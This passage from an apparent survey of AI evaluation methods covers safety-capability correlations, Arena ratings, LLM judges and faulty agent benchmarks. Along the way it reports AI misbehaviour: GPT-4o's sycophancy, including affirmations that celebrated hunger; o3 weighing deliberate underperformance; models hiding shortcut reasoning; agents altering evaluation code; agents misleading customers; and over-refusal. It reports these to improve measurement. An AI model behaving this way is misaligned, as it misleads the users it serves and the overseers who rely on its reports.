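Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 24 measured only unsafe behaviour and one explicitly tested for over-refusal. Some of the others reported how well the agent did its ordinary work, which also helps identify agents that are safe only because they do very little.

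People can also disagree about which requests are harmless. *Blind Refusal* examines requests for help getting around unjust or absurd rules. Unlike XSTest prompts, these involve breaking a rule, but refusing them may still be a mistake. An over-refusal rate therefore depends on someone's view of which requests a model should accept.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Even a test that measures both directions may partly measure something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argued that developers could present a more capable model as a safer one, because many safety scores rise with capability anyway. They computed a capability score for each model from the first principal component of twelve ordinary benchmarks, which accounted for about 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety score, arranged so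 that higher meant safer:

| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, answer given in the text | Social stereotypes | 0.77 |
| BBQ, answer not given | Social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
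| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The two halves of BBQ correlated with capability in opposite directions, and the BBQ accuracy score that developers usually report can combine the two.

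Across chat models, the Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues include in their reliability profile, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. Someone who used the Brier score to compare the honesty of two models' confidence would therefore largely be comparing how much they know.

Two years later, the finding holds for some tests, including BBQ accuracy, but is weaker as a general statement. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other safety tests, but the average difference was only 0.04. It included WMDP among the tests of unsafe behaviour and counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, so its score reflects unwillingness to answer as well as any lack of knowledge.

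The relationship between capability and safe behaviour also depends on which models are in the sample. Wang and colleagues gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, those with more general knowledge tended to behave less safely (a correlation of −0.44), but among 40 models the correlation was only −0.16. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 with 21 models to 0.34 with 41. Both changes could be due to chance. Among the more knowledgeable models, safety scores in the blackmail and leaking scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, where 1 is safest, so capability alone doesn't determine how a model behaves.

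When safety scores correlate highly with capability, the test may be measuring capability rather than safety, or capable models may really be safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues allow for the second possibility and conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that scaling up models won't solve. A company choosing a model still benefits from an improvement that came from general capability, provided the test measures the risk in question, but it can't treat the higher score as evidence of extra safety work.

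### Order, level of risk and release

A richer evaluation can change the order of models, the judged level of risk, or the decision to release a model, but not necessarily all three. Suppose a company will release a model only if its failure rate on a safety test is below 5%. One test gives failure rates of 1% for model X and 2% for model Y. Another gives 3% and 2%, which reverses the order but leaves both models fit for release. A third gives 20% and 30%, which keeps the original order but rules out both models.

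Good evidence shows that safety rankings change with what is measured. The study of 56 benchmarks found this on a large scale, and Wang and colleagues found it among 18 models on three tests. A buyer who compares models by one safety score could pick a different model using another score.

These studies give weaker evidence that the judged level of risk changes with what is measured. GPT-5.4 scored 0.04 on AgentHarm and 0.24 on ODCV-Bench, but the two benchmarks test for different dangers, so both scores could be right. Li and colleagues argue that more realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. In OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools, they cite unsafe rates of 50–86% on safety-vulnerable tasks. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent had a failure rate of 23.9%. OpenAgentSafety and ToolEmu tested different models on different tasks, so realism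 is only one possible reason for the gap.

Grading the same runs more fully is a cleaner comparison. When Cao and colleagues did this with corrupt successes, GPT-5 stayed in first place, but its rate of acceptable results fell. Scoring refusals of both harmful and harmless requests can have a similar effect. Llama 3 8B, for example, still complies with few harmful requests but also refuses many harmless ones. Neither comparison estimates how much harm a model would cause in use, and Wang and colleagues say their outside tests don't either.

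None of these studies followed an actual release decision. Desai and colleagues list the benchmarks that companies reported with recent models, but a company may report a score that didn't affect its decision to release the model. To test the effect on releases, researchers would need a developer's decision rule, written down in advance, and two decisions on the same model, one based on the usual score and one on the fuller set of measurements.

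## Whether high average ratings can hide unsafe behaviour

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT partly because test users had, on average, liked it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. Public leaderboard ratings are based on much the same kind of evidence about what users like.

### From votes to a rating

The best-known of these leaderboards is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask visitors to compare answers instead of marking them because thousands of people would never apply the same marking scale.

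A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one rating, r, and predicts votes from the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A) / 400))

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. The formula turns each 64% into a gap of 100 points. A is then 200 points above C and should win 76% of the votes between them, even if the two have never been compared directly. The formula is closely related to the item response model, with an opponent in place of an item.

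Visitors are reasonable judges of ordinary answers. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check a sample of the comparisons. Visitors agreed with these experts 73–83% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 79–90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors. They acknowledge that their study covers helpfulness but overlooks safety.

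Harmful requests are too rare on the site to affect a rating much. An automatic filter flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe. A model that wins 60% of its votes against a rival is 70 points ahead. If it lost every vote on that 3% of requests, its lead would shrink by only about 13 points. But it might win those votes instead, because someone who asks for help with a scam will probably vote for the model that helps. If it won all of them, its lead would grow by about 9 points.

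### Two groups that add up to a tie

Two models can get the same rating because voters can't tell them apart or because voters are divided over them. For example, half of a site's visitors might want blunt criticism of their plans and the other half encouragement. If model A is blunt and model B is encouraging, A might win 80% of the first group's votes but only 20% of the second group's. A would then win half the votes overall and the two would tie, just as they would if every visitor were indifferent between them.

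The rating gap also depends on who votes. If the first group made up 70% of the visitors, A would win 62% of the votes and lead by 85 points, even with the same models and the same individual tastes. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

It is hard to establish how much real users disagree. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), the Arena data it analyzed don't identify voters. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used an older release that identifies them, and ranked up to 20 models separately for each of 115 active users. On average, these personal rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking when computed with Bradley–Terry, and 0.43 when computed with Elo, a method from chess that adjusts ratings after each vote.

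They read this as strong evidence that the overall ranking fails most people, but some of the 115 had cast as few as 25 votes. With 20 models, that gives each model only two or three appearances, and rankings based on so few votes would look chaotic even if everyone had the same taste. The large gap between two methods applied to the same votes also suggests that estimation error explains a good part of the apparent disagreement. Tastes surely differ, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

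### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the ChatGPT case, users' immediate reactions favoured a model that could harm them. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model did not only flatter users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

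The company had checked the update in several ways before release:

- Its standard test sets, including those for behaviour, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version, people seemed to like it. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns.
- Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.
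- The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm done by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy.

A few people were uneasy about the update, but test results were good and users were happy. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

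OpenAI thinks the training changes, which looked harmless individually, together caused the damage by weakening the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One change rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the model had just been trained to earn. A bias in those ratings would have raised the test result along with the sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

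In the second account, OpenAI committed to treating issues such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B results are good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight.

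This is the clearest case of good average ratings helping an unsafe model get released. The account is OpenAI's own, and it omits the figures behind "looked good" and "seemed to like it". More measurements alone would not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI already had several kinds of evidence, but none of its formal tests measured the fault, and the one source that hinted at it could not block the release.

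### Ten models trained by AI agents

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger comparison of ratings with safety results. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea of AI systems building better AI systems. In the experiment, ten leading models, acting as agents, each received the same NVIDIA base model, which hadn't been trained for chat. Each agent had six days, 1,000 hours of GPU time and $300 for its own model calls to turn the base model into the best assistant it could. The instructions didn't mention safety.

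The researchers then tested the ten resulting models on 20 benchmarks and had people compare them in blind tests, both online and at a conference. NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, served as a reference. The table gives each model's rating, corrected for answer length and formatting, and its results on two safety tests. StrongREJECT measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, and FORTRESS measures the risk in its answers to prompts written to draw out dangerous material. Lower scores are safer on both tests.

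| Agent that trained the model | Rating | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,095 | 1.2 | 57.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,038 | 34.4 | 55.3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,025 | 1.2 | 23.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,024 | 1.2 | 34.8 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1,002 | 2.6 | 43.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 982 | 1.0 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 981 | 43.6 | 53.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 938 | 31.4 | 36.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | 934 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
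| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 887 | 12.2 | 32.4 |
| NVIDIA's own assistant | 1,094 | 1.0 | 48.5 |

Across the ten models, the rank correlation between rating and StrongREJECT score is about zero, so a buyer could not have used the ratings alone to tell which models help with harmful requests. The models trained by MiMo and Gemini are 44 points apart in rating, which is within the margin of error, yet one gave almost no harmful help and the other gave more than any other model in the table.

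Higher-rated models tended to have higher FORTRESS risk, but the correlation of about 0.55 was not statistically significant. With only ten models, it would have to reach about 0.65. How safe a model appears also depends on the safety test, as the top-rated model had the highest FORTRESS risk but one of the lower StrongREJECT scores.

The Step-trained model had the lowest risk score on both tests, but it refused 22.8% of the harmless prompts in FORTRESS, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA's assistant. As with over-refusal tests in general, the low risk score means little without the refusal rate on harmless prompts. The refusals may partly explain the model's low human rating, but nearly a quarter of its answers were also very short, which voters disliked anyway.

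Ratings tracked capability better than safety. Before correction for style, their rank correlation with progress on 12 capability benchmarks was 0.73. They correlated most strongly with WildBench (0.95), in which an LLM judge scores chat answers. They barely correlated with the competition mathematics test AIME (0.10). The model with the highest AIME score ranked eighth with voters, partly because it often used up its allowed length on reasoning that voters never saw.

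An LLM judge that shares people's tastes may also share their blind spots, so the near-perfect match with WildBench doesn't make such a judge a safeguard against unsafe behaviour. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of whether a model behaves as intended.

Length strongly affected the votes. The longer answer won 72% of those that had a winner. It won 57% when the two answers were similar in length, and 81% when one was more than about seven times as long as the other. The DeepSeek-trained model, which came last, typically wrote only 61 tokens, or a few sentences.

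In a second stage, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own model and three more days. Eight of the ten models closed some of the gap to NVIDIA's assistant, but safety improved in some cases and worsened in others. The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 points on NVIDIA's assistant and wrote much longer answers, and its StrongREJECT score (lower is safer) fell from 12.2 to 1.2. The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 points, but its StrongREJECT score rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

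Training on the votes can't explain that rise, because MiniMax was the only agent that did not train on them. Each agent ran only once, on one fairly small base model and without any safety goal, so the results are limited evidence of how a company's finished products compare. They do show that a model can become more popular and more likely to give harmful help at the same time, and that its rating does not reveal the increase in harmful help.

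### Submitting the version that voters like best

Developers can also use votes to choose which version of a model to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could withhold scores they didn't like. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

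Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result, because the highest score usually reflects luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the two scores' margins of error overlap. They do, which means the difference was noise, but a developer that keeps only the higher score benefits from that noise.

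The size of the effect is disputed. The paper's simulations show a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions but about 50 from testing twenty, and these figures are hard to reconcile. Arena replies that such results depend on how much the researchers chose to make the simulated versions differ. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades as new votes come in. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions privately, but a score from before release stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

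Fresh votes remove the luck but don't change what the developer selected for. Arena said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, Arena's operators see nothing wrong with private testing that helps models suit millions of people. That defence is fair where people can judge from a single answer what is good for them, but the GPT-4o update also suited its test users.

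### How far corrections to the rating help

Arena's defenders have improved the rating in several ways, starting with style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the difference in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry model. For length alone, it becomes:

log₁₀(odds that A wins) = (r_A − r_B) / 400 + γ × d

d = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of both lengths)

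The votes determine γ, the strength of the preference for length. Suppose γ is 0.6 and A's answers have 600 tokens while B's have 200, so that d is 0.5. Even if A and B have equal ratings, the odds are 2 to 1 in A's favour. The ordinary model would rate A 120 points higher, while the corrected one attributes the whole lead to length.

When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang corrected the rankings for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena has since made the corrected ranking its default. The correction's makers admit that it can go too far, because some answers are longer for a good reason, such as working through a problem step by step.

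The correction largely addresses the complaint that models can win votes by padding their answers, but it does little about safety. The ratings in the RSI Arena table already include it, and the model with the most FORTRESS risk is still at the top.

A later version also corrects for emoji and tone. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and that Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 dropped once it allowed for this. The correction can still miss sycophancy, because the classifier that labels the tone has instructions to ignore what the user wrote. It can detect gushing, but not a calm answer that agrees with a dangerous plan.

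Separate ratings by category account for differences between users better than one overall rating does. In one test by Chiang and colleagues, with an LLM as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but on only 53% of those about films. A programmer and a film fan could reasonably draw different conclusions from these results, but an overall rating would not show them the difference.

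*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) takes this as far as it can go by replacing each model's fixed rating with one that depends on the prompt, z:

P(A beats B on z) = σ(θ_A(z) − θ_B(z))

A language model estimates every θ from the prompt, so each request gets its own leaderboard. If the people who want bluntness ask about code and those who want encouragement ask about essays, A and B are no longer tied. If both groups ask the same question in the same words, the tie remains, because nothing in the prompt indicates which answer the person wants.

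For a harmful request, even this leaderboard would only predict which answer voters prefer. A separate category for harmful requests would have the same weakness if the people making the requests also voted on the answers. Chiang and colleagues suggested a parallel mechanism for evaluating safety. Its judges would need to be people who did not make the request and who have some way of knowing what harm the answer could do.

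## Whether the route to a result can be judged reliably

A program that compares two databases gives the same answer every time, but deciding whether an agent misled a customer takes interpretation, which evaluators usually leave to another language model. Critics of process-level evaluation therefore object that it replaces a clear-cut measure with a doubtful one. The strength of this objection depends on how often the judge models are wrong and how clear-cut the outcome measure was to begin with.

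### How often LLM judges are right

The finding that 27–78% of successes on τ-bench were corrupt depends on GPT-5's verdicts as a judge, which Cao and colleagues checked in several ways. Where GPT-5 flagged an action as unnecessary or forbidden, they compared the agent's actions with the list of actions the task required. They found an extra action in 60 of the 67 calls flagged as unnecessary and 155 of the 171 flagged as forbidden. For other kinds of problem, they reviewed 150 random verdicts by hand and agreed with 134 (89.3%). They also reviewed all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had classed as corrupt successes, and confirmed the verdict for 93.8% of GPT-5's own runs, 94.4% of Kimi's and 95.2% of Mistral's.

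Removing the unconfirmed cases barely changes the results. The corrupt share of airline successes falls from 27% to about 25% for GPT-5, from 38% to 36% for Kimi, and from 78% to 74% for Mistral.

All these checks start from the violations the judge reported, so they can't show how many it missed. Missed violations are a particular concern here because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models being judged. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists a preference for answers from the judge's own model family among the known biases of LLM judges. A judge with that bias might overlook violations in its own runs.

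Even so, bias alone is unlikely to explain GPT-5's lead over Mistral. The judge cleared 73% of GPT-5's airline successes and 22% of Mistral's. For GPT-5's real record to be as bad as Mistral's, the judge would have had to miss violations in about 70% of the GPT-5 runs it cleared.

The judge's precision, here the share of its accusations that are correct, also depends on how common violations are:

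precision = v × r / (v × r + (1 − v) × f)

Here v is the share of runs that contain a violation, r is the share of those runs that the judge catches, and f is the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. Suppose r is 0.9 and f is 0.05. If half of all runs contain a violation, 95% of the judge's flags are correct, but if only a tenth do, 67% are. A judge's flags may therefore be much less reliable on better agents than on error-prone ones, even if the judge hasn't changed.

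Some questions are also harder to judge than others. Deciding whether an instruction is ambiguous leaves much more room for error than checking whether a quoted price matches the database. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether failures on τ-bench's airline tasks were the agent's fault or the task's. GPT-5 identified 23 of the 25 tasks that human reviewers considered faulty, but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude identified 24 of the faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 9 sound ones.

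The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, then judged the same answers under 12 differently worded sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Most of the variation arose between instructions meant to be equivalent.

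The harmful rate for copyright items moved by 39.6 percentage points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so the swing may reflect an unclear standard as much as an unstable judge. Copyright items make up a quarter of the benchmark, so a swing of that size moves the overall rate by about 10 points.

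The order of the models was steadier. Zhang measured it with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The average was 0.89, which for six models, or 15 pairs, means that fewer than one pair on average changed order between two wordings. DeepSeek consistently ranked as the least safe, but close competitors such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often swapped places.

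A judge like this can separate clearly different models, but it is a poor basis for certifying that a model's rate of harmful answers is below a fixed limit. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was most accurate, and the study covered single answers rather than agents' trajectories.

### Faulty tasks

The outcome measure also has errors. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited τ-bench and corrected 24 of its 50 airline tasks. In one task, the answer key included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the airline's rules allow this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, so an agent that followed the rules failed. Another key accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected one with three free bags, although both were valid.

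The corrections changed which model came first:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. Some of the general rise in scores may have come from easier tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues also added missing details to vague customer instructions.

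Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 of the 50 tasks in a separate audit. The two audits agreed on 41 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Excluding the flagged tasks raised 13 agents' average pass^5, the share of tasks solved in all five runs, from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies an average of about 1.6% on the flagged tasks.

The number of faults found also depends on who reviews the tasks, and perhaps on the edition of the benchmark. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, repaired only six of its 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard excludes the tasks with known problems and bases its main results on the remaining 26.

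The corrupt-success figures seem to include the faulty tasks. GPT-5's 32 corrupt airline cases were 27% of its successes, and it succeeded in 60% of its runs. That implies about 200 runs, or 50 tasks with four runs each. The figures for Kimi and Mistral give nearly the same total. Subtracting the 24 faulty tasks might not work, because the studies may have used different editions. Task 45 is a request to cancel a flight in one study and a dispute about a certificate in another.

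Faulty tasks could make the corrupt share look too high. If an answer key requires a forbidden action, any agent that passes has broken a rule, but the task is at fault. If a key rejects correct work, some honest successes aren't counted.

A deliberately harsh count removes every case in which an agent's actions broke a rule, as if the task were always at fault, along with the judge's false accusations. At least 17 of GPT-5's 32 cases, 20 of Kimi's 36 and 37 of Mistral's 63 would remain, or about 14%, 21% and 46% of the models' airline successes. Most of these involve false statements to the customer or promises the agent didn't keep, although a few of the broken promises came from conversations that ended too early.

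The retail results also suggest that faulty answer keys were not the main cause of corrupt successes. According to Cuadron and colleagues, wrong keys limited scores to around 92% in retail, compared with around 70% in the airline tasks. If faulty keys were the main cause, retail should have had a far smaller share of corrupt successes. Its shares were 27%, 56% and 76%, about as high as in the airline tasks or higher. The exact airline percentages are doubtful, but the problem is probably real.

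One airline run shows how badly a database check can misjudge an agent. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the rules didn't allow. GPT-5 refused and found her a new flight for $186. The program playing the customer agreed to the booking but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made it. The run passed because the database hadn't changed. According to Cao and colleagues, it would have failed if GPT-5 had booked the flight the customer wanted.

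*Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic checks for agent tasks, found that in 24 of τ²-bench's airline tasks, the reference solution doesn't change the database, so a database check alone can't distinguish good service from no service. It also altered the reference solutions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents in a computer terminal. The official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions, but only 15 of the 44 had the same effect as the original. Some of the other 29 might still be acceptable, but confirming that would require a closer look.

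### Valid routes that nobody expected

A better argument for grading results is that an agent may find a good solution its evaluators didn't think of. El Filali and Bedar, who draw on guidance from Anthropic, list rigid grading of the path among the common causes of misleading agent scores, because it lowers the scores of agents that reach correct results through different steps. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises developers not to enforce a fixed sequence of tools on complex tasks. It suggests looser checks that still examine the steps, such as asking an LLM judge whether they solved the problem safely.

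Many differences between routes seem harmless. Cuadron and colleagues compared each run with a successful one on two counts: the number of actions that changed something, such as cancelling a booking, and the number of lookups. On the airline tasks, each additional mismatch in actions that changed something cut GPT-5's odds of success by 87%. Each mismatch in lookups cut them by about 4%, which could have been chance. The contrast is partly due to the benchmark grading the final database, which lookups don't change. It is still a reason not to penalize an agent merely for an extra search.

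Scores based on resemblance to earlier solutions are the most exposed to this problem. Sahoo and colleagues' software labels the steps of a coding run without an LLM judge, and it matched the consensus of five people and two language models on 93.8% of the steps tested. But reliable step labels don't guarantee a sound verdict on the whole run. Of the 122 runs the software classed as lucky, 15 took valid alternative approaches, and scores also depend on which successful runs serve as the reference.

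Checks against explicit rules largely avoid the problem. If an airline requires consent before a charge, an agent can search for flights in any order as long as it gets consent before charging. Cao and colleagues use checks of this kind, but acknowledge that their method can't detect breaches of unwritten professional norms.

El Filali and Bedar also say that raters agree more on pass-or-fail grades than on five-point scales, because people differ over what separates a 3 from a 4. This is plausible, but they give no data for it. Even if true, it doesn't support grading only outcomes, since evaluators can also grade each process check as pass or fail. Raters can also agree on a wrong verdict, as everyone who applied the faulty answer key for the $150 certificate would have done.

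Another objection is that an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still shown that it can succeed, and that separate tests can check for dangerous behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark should predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so evaluators need to know whether it would still succeed under different conditions.

They tested this with 13 sound airline tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant a forbidden credit, refund or upgrade. An airline whose customers are pushier than the benchmark's would soon see this difference in practice. The models are old and the sample is small, but the example shows how reading the logs can help predict behavior that the pass rate doesn't capture.

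### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal things that their actions and results don't. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on an assessment of its abilities, then answered honestly. An evaluator who saw only its answers could not have distinguished it from a model that had never considered underperforming.

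A model can continue a behaviour after it stops mentioning it. Suppose a developer penalizes a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. An evaluator who counted mentions would see the same improvement in both cases.

A model's admission is therefore much better evidence than its silence. If a model writes that it has found the test answers online, an evaluator can check the log to see whether it opened the page and copied them. The evaluator learns little from the absence of such a statement, especially when training may have discouraged the model from making one.

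Correct reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct action either. Kimi converted a flight's time correctly in its written reasoning, but then told the customer that the 11 pm flight left at 5 pm. Comparing the message with the flight data exposed the error, which an evaluator who read only the reasoning would have missed.

For the same reason, El Filali and Bedar recommend checking the mail server's log instead of asking an agent whether it sent an email. The log has to be complete, and the agent must be unable to alter it, because agents have sometimes altered evaluation code to report success. With such a log and a written rule, two evaluators can check the same violation and usually settle any disagreement by pointing to a line in the log and a line in the rule. They have no comparable way to settle a disagreement about whether an agent reasoned badly or meant to deceive.

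Less certain judgements can still be useful as leads. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the acceptable kind of error depends on the purpose. An evaluator looking for runs in which an agent deleted a database can let an LLM judge flag too many, then check each flagged run by hand, since the main danger is missing a real case. To estimate how often agents mislead customers, the evaluator needs to know how often the judge wrongly flags a run and how often it misses a real case, which requires people to label a sample of both flagged and cleared runs.

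## Whether several measurements can guide a decision

An airline that has an agent's full profile, with every violation labelled, still has to decide whether to use the agent. Defenders of the single score object that the airline must weigh the measurements anyway to decide, using hidden weights that even the person applying them may not know.

Three invented systems, scored from 0 to 1, show how much the rule matters:

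| System | Usefulness | Robustness | Safety | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | **0.767** | 0.712 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.740 | **0.735** | 0.62 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.660 | 0.660 | **0.66** |

The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three, so A's strengths make up for its poor safety. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, so halving any one score lowers the result by about 21%, however good the others are. This method ranks B first. The minimum uses only the worst score and ranks C first.

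Weights have a similar effect. If safety has weight w in an average and the other two scores share the rest equally, the totals are 0.95 − 0.55w for A, 0.80 − 0.18w for B and 0.66 for C. A leads until w reaches about 0.41, B leads from there to about 0.78, and C leads above that. A buyer who picks B from the table has therefore acted as if safety had a weight between about 41% and 78%.

The objection is partly right, because a choice implies something about weights. But the range of possible weights is wide, and the buyer doesn't need an exact figure. Another buyer could also use the same table to choose C, which nobody could do with only the three averages.

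### What an average takes for granted

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates three questions about a combined score: whether its parts share a scale, whether the trade-offs it allows are acceptable, and whether the result holds beyond the tested cases.

Scores on different tests may not be comparable even if they all range from 0 to 1. Suppose that real systems always score between 0.30 and 0.70 on the safety test, and an evaluator rescales that range to run from 0 to 1. The safety scores of A, B and C become 0.25, 0.80 and 0.90. The arithmetic mean now puts B first with 0.80 and A last with 0.72, although no system's behavior has changed. Equal weights don't prevent this, because a test with widely spread scores has more influence on the total than one on which all systems score about the same.

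Some failures shouldn't be offset by good results elsewhere, even when all the results are on a common scale. Reynolds imagines a law firm that wants an AI system to draft research memos for lawyers to check. The firm decides that a citation nobody can trace is unacceptable in a final memo, however good the rest is. An average would let good reasoning make up for such a citation. That might be fine in a general index of legal ability, but not when deciding what to send to clients.

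The question of reach would remain even if the firm had solved the other two. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in its drafts. The system could still miss an important case in a fifth of its searches. Neither test measured missed cases, so combining the two percentages would not show how common they are. Reynolds gives a real example of overreach. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases, but independent researchers later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

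### Combining rankings

Evaluators can avoid the problem of scale by using only the order in which each test ranks the systems. But the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. The conditions are then:

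- No single task determines the overall ranking by itself.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on which other models took part.
- The method produces a consistent ranking whatever the tasks' rankings are.

The third condition is the one that popular methods tend to break. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, nine tasks rank three models, here called J, K and L, and then a fourth model, M, joins:

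| Number of tasks | Order before M joins | Order after M joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | J, K, L | J, K, M, L |
| 3 | K, L, J | K, M, L, J |
| 2 | L, J, K | L, J, K, M |

One common method, mean win rate, counts how often each model beats another. At first, models J and K have ten wins each, and L has seven. After model M joins the comparison, K moves ahead of J, 19 wins to 16, although the order of J and K on each task is the same as before.

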